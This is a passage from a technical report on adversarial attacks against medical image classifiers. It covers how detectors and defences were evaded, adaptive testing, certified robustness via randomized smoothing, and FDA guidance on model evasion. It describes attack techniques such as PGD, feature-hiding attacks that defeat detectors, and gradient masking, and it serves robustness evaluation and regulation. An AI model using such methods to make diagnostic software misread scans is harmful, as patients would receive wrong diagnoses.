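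Pang, Yan and colleagues (2025) offer a more demanding example from outside medicine in *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations*. Their purifier contains two networks that reconstruct the image differently, and the classifier averages its answers for the two versions. During training, the team encouraged the networks' gradients to point in different directions, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that works through both networks.

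The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the purifier and the classifier. The attacks include 30-step PGD and AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255, with versions that use BPDA or EOT where appropriate. The accuracy reported for each defence is the lowest that any version of the attack produced. The purifier raised accuracy from below 10% to over 20% under one attack and over 30% under the other.

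These gains are modest compared with the near-perfect detection scores above, but the test included the defence. The purifier works partly by disrupting the gradients that an attacker would follow, so Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is an important check. The experiments used photographs of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, so they give little evidence of how the purifier would perform on a full-size X-ray or whether its reconstruction would preserve a faint lesion.

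### The record of broken defences

In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Six were significantly less effective than their developers believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

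Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at a leading conference in 2018 that claimed robustness against white-box attacks, except those with proofs, so they couldn't have picked only the easy targets. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking caused by their design. The team broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training, and one of them had claimed an accuracy of only 16% at a budget of 0.015.

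In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although the developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack, for example, is a useful minimum test for a classifier, but it doesn't adjust its objective to account for a detector placed in front of the classifier.

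Adding the three studies together gives 30 of 32 defences wholly or partly broken. This isn't a failure rate for the field, because the studies chose their targets in different ways and the defences protected classifiers of digits and everyday photographs. The results still support starting with a low probability that a new defence is robust, as in the earlier calculations.

A more recent paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), describes the same cycle of proposed and broken defences. According to the paper, adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The paper concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and practical robustness for the image-and-text systems it studies.

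### When does adaptive testing end?

A developer could object that adaptive testing never ends, because each attack suggests a repair that can itself be attacked. For example, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.042 on attacked retinal photographs, so a developer could reverse its rule to reject images that look too normal and get an AUROC of 0.958 against that particular attack. An attacker who knew about the new rule would presumably aim for an average score instead of the lowest possible one. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, but their method doesn't require the features to be as close as possible to the centre of a cluster.

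By definition, testers carry out an adaptive attack after the developers have finished the defence, and the result applies to that version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test data used once at the end of an ordinary machine learning experiment. If the developers change the defence in response, the old attack becomes part of development and the new version needs its own test.

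Stopping there doesn't prove that the next attack would fail, but a manufacturer can finish an evaluation on schedule without claiming to have found every weakness.

Adding detectors also increases false alarms, which limits how long the cycle of attack and repair can go on. If three detectors each independently reject 10% of clean scans, together they reject about 27%, a rate few radiology departments could tolerate.

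### Dependence on the tester's skill

The second objection is that an adaptive attack measures the tester's ingenuity as much as the defence. Yao and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. They compared four adaptive attacks on the same retinal classifier at the same budget of 1/256. One imitated the features of a randomly chosen image, two targeted a particular detector, and the fourth was their own. The table gives the detectors' AUROC:

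| Attack | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a random image | 0.751 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| Targets kernel density | 0.516 | 0.865 | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| Targets LID | 0.876 | 0.854 | 0.934 | 0.962 |
| Hides features in all layers | 0.742 | 0.064 | 0.783 | 0.600 |

The attack on kernel density was the best one against that detector. The attack on LID, however, left LID with an AUROC of 0.934, while the attack that hid features in every layer reduced it to 0.783 without using LID's formula. A developer who tried only the attack designed for LID could have called the test adaptive and reported a robust detector. (The study also tried a fifth attack, but its published retinal scores are identical to another attack's scores on X-rays, which looks like a copying error.)

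Small changes to the attack's search method also affected detection. On X-rays, kernel density caught 50.5% of the images when the team added its new term to PGD, but only 6.8% when the team added it to the basic iterative method. The two methods differ mainly in that PGD starts from a random point.

The objection is a good reason to distrust failed adaptive attacks but not successful ones, because anyone can check a successful image on the defended system. The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues can also reveal a weak attack before anyone treats its failure as evidence of robustness.

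Independent testers can also help if they design their own objective. If they only reran the developers' code, they would probably miss the same weaknesses the developers did.

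## What a robustness report allows a reader to conclude

An independent tester designing a new attack needs to know what the developers claimed and what they have already tried. A hospital needs the same information to interpret a figure for accuracy under attack. Most of the items below come from a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who included each recommendation because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong.

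| Item | What the report should state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and allowed changes | Which result would refute the claim |
| Budget | The measure, size, pixel scale, image size and processing step where it applies | How large the change is on the actual scan |
| Attack settings | Loss, step size, steps, starting points, queries and stopping rule | How thorough the search was |
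| Convergence | Accuracy after a search twice as long | Whether more steps would have found more errors |
| Attack families | The families tried and the families left out | Whether the claim extends beyond pixel noise |
| Adaptation | Which parts of the defended system the attack took into account | Whether an attacker who knew the defence would succeed |
| Sample | The number of images and patients, and how the testers chose them | How well the figure applies to other patients |
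| Worst case per image | The share of images that survive every attack | Accuracy against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image |

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to treat their list as a pass-or-fail test. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences they knew, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not. The list is more useful for finding gaps in a report than for scoring it.

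### Stating a claim that someone could refute

"Our classifier is robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that the classifier correctly diagnoses at least 70% of a given set of X-rays under any change of up to two grey levels per pixel, even if the attacker has a full copy of the software. Anyone who can make it misdiagnose more than 30% of the set within those limits has refuted the claim. Carlini and colleagues say attackers must also keep to the stated limits. If a defence is claimed to withstand $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim.

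The attacker's goal affects which measure of accuracy to report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and an attack hides all 50 without changing any other diagnosis. A classifier that was perfect before the attack still has an accuracy of 95%, although it now misses every patient with the disease. A report should therefore give accuracy under attack separately for diseased and healthy patients.

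In tests by Bortsova and colleagues, AUROC on retinal photographs under a PGD transfer attack fell from 0.72 to 0.37 when the perturbation budget rose from $\epsilon = 0.01$ to $\epsilon = 0.04$. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would think each change was twice its real size.

Bortsova and colleagues advise testers to tune the budget to the type of image, state what limited it and explain how they measured that limit. In their study the limit was visibility, which the first authors judged by comparing altered and original images side by side. The noise was most noticeable on X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues think a blinded study with medical experts would be a better test, and suggest that papers print the images at full size or enlarged so that readers can judge the visibility themselves.

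Shuffled FGSM noise, used as a control, reduced the retinal AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73 at $\epsilon = 0.06$, so some of the damage at that budget came from degrading the image.

### Showing that the search was thorough

A result reported only as "PGD, 20 steps" is weak evidence of robustness. It is more convincing if the report adds that doubling to 40 steps did not fool the model on any more images. Carlini and colleagues recommend this doubling test and at least 10 random starting points. For everyday photographs with pixel changes limited to 8/255, they say white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one study needed a million white-box steps. They see little reason to assume that an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

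PGD can pass the doubling test without finding the worst change because, as Croce and Hein found, it can level off too early. A different kind of search is a useful check, and Carlini and colleagues' list includes at least one attack that needs no gradients and one that uses only the final diagnosis. Such attacks can get past some forms of gradient masking, although the gradient-free ones available in 2019 did poorly against randomised defences. A cruder check is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random changes fool the classifier on an image where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improving.

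The number of attacks in a table can be misleading if some are near-copies of each other, such as PGD and the basic iterative method. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because the training has tuned the defence to that attack.

If a system has a defence, the testers can remove it and repeat the attack. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is stopping it. If the defence makes random choices, the testers can hold those choices constant and check that the attack then succeeds.

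A report should also explain why the developers expected the defence to work and how they tried to get around it. Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, then looked for more in its source code. They accept that some of the techniques they defeated may have merit, but say that showing this convincingly requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the attack that did best against it. The most useful format would be a file with one line per image, giving the original result, the result of each attack and the size of the smallest change that worked. Readers could then calculate the worst case for any combination of attacks or any group of patients.

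Releasing code and trained models saves later testers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues note that in one re-examination of published defences, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### What medical papers report

Bortsova and colleagues knew of no published study of adversarial robustness in medical imaging that stated a threat model. They also found that many studies had not tuned their attacks and that some left out attack settings. They drew on a handful of early papers, not a systematic survey, but some later papers discussed above have similar gaps. In 2022, Rodriguez and colleagues left the unit of $\epsilon$ unclear, and in 2026, Pal and colleagues gave neither budgets nor step counts for their comparison attacks.

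Other papers use the word "robustness" for tests without an attacker. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* gives its classifier a "composite robustness score" of 0.958 and reports that noise, blur and changes in brightness reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 94.1%. *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* reports, under the heading "Robustness evaluation", that the highest level of random noise reduced accuracy from 99.21% to 98.4%. These results are useful for judging how the classifiers handle poor image quality, but a reader can conclude almost nothing from them about deliberate attacks.

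*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that this kind of testing is more practical than worst-case testing for judging a model under realistic disturbances. Xian and colleagues take a similar position.

Medical researchers also have general reporting checklists, including CLAIM for imaging AI, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. These are mainly meant to make studies of ordinary performance transparent, so a completed checklist does not replace the items in the table above.

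### What a manufacturer can keep confidential

A full report could help an attacker build a substitute model. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers take protective measures if users might have a motive to manipulate the output and could alter the input without detection, especially if the system affects important clinical or financial decisions. One such measure is to withhold the network's architecture and pretraining, the names of any public training datasets, and details of the patients, scanners and protocols in the data.

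They do not recommend hiding the evaluation methods or the description of the test data, because that makes it harder to ensure that the system is safe. For private evaluations of closed products, by the manufacturer or another organisation, however, they advise against publishing the robustness test procedure, including the attacks and their settings.

Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's principle in computer security, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow small secrets, such as an encryption key, if the owner can easily replace them and attackers can't extract them by querying the system. A model's architecture is a poor secret by both standards, because replacing it means training and validating a new model, and attackers may be able to copy the model's behaviour through queries.

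The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer keeps its design private but doesn't count that secrecy as robustness. It could give the full report to a regulator or independent laboratory in confidence, and publish the threat model, budget, test data and results. The case for also hiding the attack settings seems weaker. An attacker learns little from knowing that a tester ran PGD for 1,000 steps, but a buyer needs that information to tell a thorough test from a poor one. It is easier to justify withholding working attack code for a weakness the manufacturer hasn't fixed.

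### Certificates as lower bounds

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, $R$. A certificate provides a lower bound. If a proof shows that no allowed change can alter the classifier's correct answer for an image, that image counts towards $R$ no matter what attacks people invent later. With $R_{\text{cert}}$ as the share of images that have such a proof,

$$R_{\text{cert}}(\epsilon) \leq R(\epsilon) \leq R_A(\epsilon).$$

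An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image that has no adversarial examples. (ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, also covers formal proofs.)

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for large networks. In its usual form, the software makes many copies of an image, adds separate random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and reports the most common answer. The network and this voting procedure together form the smoothed classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this form of smoothing.

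Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share $p$ of the distribution below it. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.25$ the radius is about 0.58.

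The proof considers what happens to the cloud of noisy copies when an attacker changes the image by $\delta$. The whole cloud shifts by $\delta$, and some copies may cross into a region where the network gives a different answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case among all networks with the same $p$, which is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The share of votes for the original answer then falls to

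$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of size 0.25 reduces the share of votes to 91% at worst, a change of 0.5 to 63%, and a change of 0.58 to 50%. These lower bounds hold for any network. The proof uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't invalidate it.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to identify the likely winner and 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence limit for $p$. If that limit was one half or less, the procedure abstained. Otherwise, it returned a radius with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$.

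### How much protection a certificate gives

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a certificate with a radius of 0.58 covers a change of only about 0.4/255 per value. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at $\sigma = 0.25$ covers about 0.6/255. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value this way, the radius would have to be 12.2, so the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. The certificate covers larger changes if they are concentrated in fewer values. With a radius of 0.58, an attacker could change 100 values by almost 15 grey levels each without changing the answer.

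Larger radii require more noise, which reduces ordinary accuracy. The results of Cohen and colleagues on everyday photographs show the cost:

| Best noise level $\sigma$ for the radius | Ordinary accuracy | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The loss of accuracy on medical images probably depends on the size of the lesion. The 45 HU cylinders in the CT study by Balli and colleagues would have a contrast of about 0.11 in a 400 HU window, less than half the noise at $\sigma = 0.25$. A network can still detect a faint object that covers hundreds of pixels, because the noise averages out, but it could easily miss a speck that covers two or three.

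The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so a manufacturer that sells the network without the voting procedure can't claim it. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, so 200 scans a day would take about six hours on similar equipment. A prediction from 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds, but the software abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies at the same 0.1% error limit. An attacker could use a change just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the software abstain. In a hospital, that might send the scan to a radiologist, so a report should include how often the system abstains under attack.

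Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but point out that most proofs cover only the images tested. With smoothing, the hospital can also certify a new scan when it arrives. If the certified radius is larger than the budget, then any alteration within the budget made before the scan arrived did not change the software's answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the software might have misread the unaltered scan too.

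### Certified results on medical images

Certification of medical imaging software is at an early stage. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first attempt to certify medical segmentation, in which software outlines organs or lesions. They combined randomized smoothing with a diffusion model that removes noise, and tested the combination on five public collections of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They report high certified overlap with the correct outlines even on heavily altered images. This result doesn't certify classifiers, which output a diagnosis rather than an outline.

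*PromptSmooth* (2024), by Hussein and colleagues, applies smoothing to medical models that compare images with written descriptions, and adjusts the wording given to the model to make it more robust to noise. On a two-category set of tissue images, certified accuracy was 73.8% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.2% at 1.0. Without the adjustment, it was 50.8% and 50.0%. If the two categories were equally common, software that gave every image the same answer would also have a certified accuracy of 50%, since no attack could change its answer. Readers should therefore compare certified accuracy with the share of the most common category.

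Some researchers use "certified" more loosely. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to limit how far an attack can distort a classifier's confidence scores, rather than its diagnoses. They group images by confidence and bound the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.1. The bound depends on how fast confidence can change near an image, which they estimate from the gradient at the image itself.

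The bound is an approximation, not a proof, because the slope may be steeper a short distance away. In tests on eight medical collections, it held for 90% to 99% of the groups, depending on the transformer and the attack. With a ResNet on three collections whose test images differed from the training images, it held for only 23% to 57%. Gradient masking could also make the bound look better than it should, because a saturated network has a gradient close to zero. Fillioux and colleagues report the cases where the bound failed and call the method an exploratory first step, but a manufacturer shouldn't present such a bound as a guarantee.

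### From a result to a claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of result supports, assuming that the report states the budget and threat model.

| What the report says | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stayed high under random noise or blur | The classifier tolerates these disturbances at the strengths tested |
| FGSM failed at this budget | This one-step attack fails at this budget, and a better attack may succeed |
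| PGD failed after a few steps, with no convergence test | A short search failed, which is slightly better evidence than the FGSM result |
| Long PGD and a gradient-free attack failed, and both passed the usual checks | The classifier is probably robust to pixel noise at this budget, if it has no separate defence |
| A transfer attack failed | Attackers limited to substitutes like the one tested would probably fail |
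| A detector caught standard attacks | The detector catches attackers who ignore it |
| An adaptive attack failed on the whole system and found planted examples | The system is probably robust under this threat model |
| Several attack families failed, scored image by image | The claim extends to the families tested, if each search was strong |
| A proof covers these images at this radius | No change within the radius alters the answers for these images |

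The strength of "probably" depends on the attack's power and the reader's starting estimate, as in the earlier calculations. A report that says only that "adversarial attacks failed", without giving a budget or settings, supports none of the claims in the right-hand column.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer tests a smoothed classifier that sorts chest X-rays into five categories. The figures in this example are invented. The attacker has a full copy of the software, succeeds by causing any wrong answer, and may change each pixel of the resized 224 by 224 greyscale image by up to 1/255. The test set has 1,000 X-rays, each from a different patient.

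The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Changing every pixel by 1/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of 0.88, so the testers certify a film only if the classifier labels it correctly and the lower limit for $p$ is at least 0.961. The short PGD attack runs for 10 steps. The adaptive attack runs for 1,000 steps from 10 starting points and averages the gradient over 100 noisy copies at each step. It succeeds on every film where another attack succeeded, so its result is also the per-image worst case across all the attacks.

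| Test | Films correct | What a reader might conclude from this row alone | What the row shows about $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | The classifier is accurate, so it is reliable | At most 91% |
| FGSM | 74% | Four in five correct diagnoses withstand attack | At most 74% |
| Short PGD | 46% | Half of the correct diagnoses withstand attack | At most 46% |
| AutoAttack | 31% | The field's standard test puts robustness at 31% | At most 31% |
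| Adaptive attack | 22% | Exactly 22% of films are safe | At most 22% |
| Certificate | 9% | The other 91% of films are vulnerable | At least 9% |

True robust accuracy on these films is between 9% and 22%. The classifier got 90 films wrong without any attack, and the testers have an adversarial example for another 690. They have certificates proving robustness for 90 films. The remaining 130 have neither a known adversarial example nor a certificate.

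A better attack might succeed on some of those 130 films, and a better proof might certify others. The smoothing certificate is stricter than the threat model requires, because it covers every $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.88. That includes changing a single pixel by 224 grey levels, although the attacker in this example may change it by only one. Comparing the two sets of results is also a check on both. If an attack succeeded on a certified film, the cause would be an error in the code or the proof, or an unlucky sample of noise.

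Unlucky samples have little effect here. If each film has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, the testers should expect no more than one false certificate among 1,000 films, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1%. Extending the result to all the patients the hospital treats adds more uncertainty. If the 1,000 patients are a random sample of them, sampling error widens the range from 9–22% to roughly 7–25%.

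A manufacturer that reported only the FGSM result would overstate robust accuracy at least threefold. If the hospital required 70%, the classifier would appear to pass, even though 10 steps of PGD would show that it fails.

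## United States guidance on evasion of medical device AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises that someone could alter an image to fool a diagnostic classifier, which it calls model evasion. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for two general security tests but doesn't ask them to run an adversarial attack. A classifier could pass both tests even if FGSM fooled it on every image.

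### How FDA reviews a device

Before selling most diagnostic software, a manufacturer sends FDA a marketing submission. In the usual kind, a 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. An AI device can qualify by comparison with a device that has no AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. When granting one, FDA can set "special controls" that later devices of that type must also meet. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

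Comparing a new device with an older one is of little use for judging how well the new one resists evasion. An older device without a classifier has no robust accuracy for the new device to match. If the older device does have a classifier, the comparison is useful only if someone has properly attacked that classifier.

The documents below differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey statutes, such as section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the regulations FDA makes under them. Final guidance sets out FDA's current thinking, but a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. In guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Draft guidance is a proposal for public comment. A recognised consensus standard is a technical document, usually from an outside body, that FDA accepts as support for a submission. Manufacturers can declare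 that they conform to it but don't have to use it.

FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still not final at the start of October 2026, and the final text may differ. For fiscal year 2026, FDA had put its completion on the "B-list" of documents that the agency intends to publish as resources permit (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months on 1 October 2026.

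### Model evasion in the January 2025 draft

Section XII of the draft, on cybersecurity, lists seven AI risks that attackers could exploit. One is model evasion, which FDA describes as crafting or modifying inputs to deceive a model into an incorrect classification. This is close to the definition of an adversarial example, but it doesn't limit the size of the change or require the correct label to stay the same. It arguably covers the lung tumours forged by Mirsky and colleagues.

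FDA also mentions adversarial attacks when it describes the risks of overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Model stealing is relevant too, because a stolen copy gives an attacker white-box access. But FDA discusses theft only as a threat to performance, intellectual property and privacy.

FDA recommends that manufacturers extend their threat models and risk assessments to cover AI and explain how their cybersecurity testing is appropriate for the model's risks. The testing should include at least malformed-input (fuzz) testing and penetration testing.

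### What fuzz and penetration tests look for

In fuzz testing, a program feeds the device large numbers of damaged or unexpected inputs and records crashes, freezes and memory errors. For example, a file header might specify 512 rows of pixels in a file that contains only 500. Badly written software could read past the end of the image into other memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

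In penetration testing, people try to break into a system they have permission to attack. They might look for default passwords, unencrypted connections or software without the latest security updates. Mirsky and colleagues in effect did a penetration test when they hid a small computer beside a hospital's CT scanner and intercepted a scan.

An optimised adversarial image is a valid file with ordinary pixel values. The software opens it, runs normally and returns a diagnosis in the correct format, so a fuzz test records no fault even though the diagnosis is wrong. The table shows which test would probably find each of three invented faults in an X-ray system.

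| Fault | Fuzz test | Penetration test | PGD on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaged file header crashes the software | Likely | Possible | No |
| A default password lets outsiders replace stored images | No | Likely | No |
| Changing each pixel by one grey level hides a pneumothorax | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely |

A tester could adapt a fuzzer to compare the diagnosis before and after each change. But if the fuzzer chose its changes at random, the search would still be extremely weak, as the earlier calculation for random noise showed. To search well, it would have to follow gradients or the model's scores, which would make it an adversarial attack.

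Penetration testing can contribute to the threat model by showing whether an outsider could reach stored images, send queries to the device or copy the model's parameters. It normally doesn't show how the classifier would respond to an altered image. A penetration team could run PGD if its instructions covered the model, but FDA doesn't ask for this in the draft.

Suppose, generously, that the two tests together had a 1% chance of exposing a classifier that is vulnerable to small image changes. By the earlier formula, passing both would raise a reader's estimate that the classifier is robust from 20% to 20.2%.

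The draft's request for an explanation may require more than its list of minimum tests. A manufacturer that names model evasion as a risk would struggle to explain how a fuzz test addresses it, and an FDA reviewer could then ask for an adversarial attack. But a manufacturer could reasonably conclude from the list alone that the two tests were enough.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict checks on inputs to control the risk of model evasion. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off.

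An invented example shows where the loss of accuracy can come from. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier can rely on either of two signs of disease. A faint texture across the lung gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, but an attacker can reverse it within the perturbation budget. A dense shadow gives the right diagnosis for only 85%, but the attacker can't alter it enough to change the diagnosis. Ordinary training makes the classifier rely on the texture, so its accuracy is 95% without an attack and 0% under attack. Adversarial training makes it rely on the shadow instead, so its accuracy is 85% either way.

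If an attacker altered a share $q$ of all images, the classifier that relies on texture would have an average accuracy of $0.95(1-q)$, which falls below 85% only when $q$ is above about 10.5%. A hospital that expects few attacks might therefore prefer the less robust classifier, although average accuracy does not reflect the harm to patients whose scans an attacker targets.

Ordinary validation shows how much accuracy a model lost through adversarial training, but only a strong attack or a certificate can show how much robustness it gained. A manufacturer needs both measurements to judge the trade-off. A manufacturer that trained and tested only with FGSM could miss catastrophic overfitting and report a large gain that doesn't exist. FDA asks for information about the trade-off but doesn't specify how to measure the gain in robustness.

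### Input checks and monitoring

FDA describes input checks as a way to ensure that data conform to expected patterns. A simple check might confirm that a file is a chest X-ray of the right size, with pixel values in the normal range. Images altered by PGD pass such checks because the attack keeps every pixel within that range. A more elaborate check would be a detector like those Yao and colleagues evaded.

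A digital signature would protect against many attacks without having to recognise adversarial noise. If the scanner signed each image with a secret key, the diagnostic software could reject any image that had been changed since, whether by FGSM or a much stronger attack. A plain hash, a short code computed from the file, is weaker because an attacker who can replace both the image and its hash can compute a new hash. A signature doesn't help if the attacker has the key or altered the patient's skin before the photograph was taken. FDA suggests hashes in its advice on poisoned training data but doesn't mention them in its advice on evasion.

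The draft also covers monitoring after a device goes on sale. FDA suggests watching for changes in the patient population, shifts in the data, and corrupted or missing values. This monitoring could reveal a new scanner that degrades every image, but it would probably miss a small number of targeted attacks because they hardly change overall accuracy.

### What manufacturers have to decide for themselves

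A manufacturer that does run an adversarial attack has to choose almost everything about it. The draft does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack family, a minimum search effort, the attacker's knowledge or a pass mark. In the worked example in the previous section, the manufacturer could submit the FGSM result of 74% instead of the adaptive result of 22%, and a reviewer would have no basis in the draft for rejecting it.

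FDA is much more specific about clinical validation. In Section X of the same draft, it recommends that manufacturers:

- set the criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically;
- show that the sample is large enough to give the study adequate power;
- keep the test data hidden from the model's developers;
- allow for the number of hypotheses they test;
- explain any departure from the plan.

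Most of this could apply to adversarial tests with little change. The success criterion would be a minimum accuracy under attack, chosen in advance for a stated budget. The manufacturer would justify the attack's power as well as the number of images. Developers would finish the defence before independent testers designed the final attack. The rule on multiple hypotheses would cover the earlier example of a developer who tried five defences and published the one that survived.

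### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The AI draft refers manufacturers to the 2023 edition of FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, which the agency has since replaced twice. The current edition, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final and applies to devices that contain AI. It has sections on threat modelling, risk assessment and testing. FDA expects more documentation for devices with greater cybersecurity risk, so a thermometer with no connections needs much less than one that helps to control a treatment.

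Some general principles in FDA's guidance could support a request for adversarial tests. FDA writes that a manufacturer's development processes should produce evidence that security controls work as designed and are effective where the device is used. If a manufacturer lists adversarial training as its control for model evasion, it needs evidence that the training works, and attacks and certificates are the practical ways to get it. The principle doesn't specify how strong the attack must be.

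FDA also treats the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure that the design should address. Researchers have reported since 2018 that undefended medical classifiers fail under attack. But security specialists often use "known vulnerability" for a documented flaw in particular software, so a manufacturer could dispute whether the phrase covers a general weakness of neural networks.

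FDA advises manufacturers who can't foresee every setting to control risks for the worst-case environment, such as the least secure network they expect. A manufacturer following this advice couldn't dismiss evasion just because a well-run hospital would keep attackers away from its images.

The guidance distinguishes security risks from ordinary safety risks, and it bases the protection a device needs partly on how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. Adversarial noise almost never arises by chance, so an analysis of accidental failures would leave it out, but an analysis of exploitability would have to include it because anyone with a copy of an undefended classifier can easily produce it.

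The FDA assesses devices against five security objectives: authenticity, which includes integrity; authorisation; availability; confidentiality; and secure, timely updates. An intruder who alters a stored scan violates integrity. The attack by a dishonest dermatologist that Finlayson and colleagues imagined is harder to classify under these objectives, because the dermatologist is an authorised user who submits a picture of the right patient, and the picture doesn't change after it enters the system. Access controls and encryption wouldn't stop this attack, and a threat model limited to intruders would omit it.

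### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the device statute in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Diagnostic software on a hospital network will often meet this definition.

The manufacturer of a cyber device must submit plans for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that provide a "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. Failure to meet this last duty is a prohibited act under the statute.

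Section 524B doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing. FDA's draft AI guidance presents its cybersecurity advice, including its advice on model evasion, as help in meeting the section's requirements, which suggests that FDA regards evasion as one of the threats the law covers. If so, "reasonable assurance" could require testing with a serious attack when a classifier's errors would endanger patients, but manufacturers and reviewers have to decide for themselves what is serious enough. FDA could also make an adversarial test compulsory, because the statute lets it add cybersecurity requirements by regulation.

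### AAMI CR515

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops standards for health technology, published a report on these threats, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515). It covers threats from data collection through to maintenance. The FDA added it to its recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026.

CR515 is a consensus report, not a full standard. AAMI (2026) explains that its committee chose this shorter format because the threats were urgent. Arnett, chief editor of the hospital technology magazine *24×7*, reports that AAMI had no immediate plans to turn the report into one.

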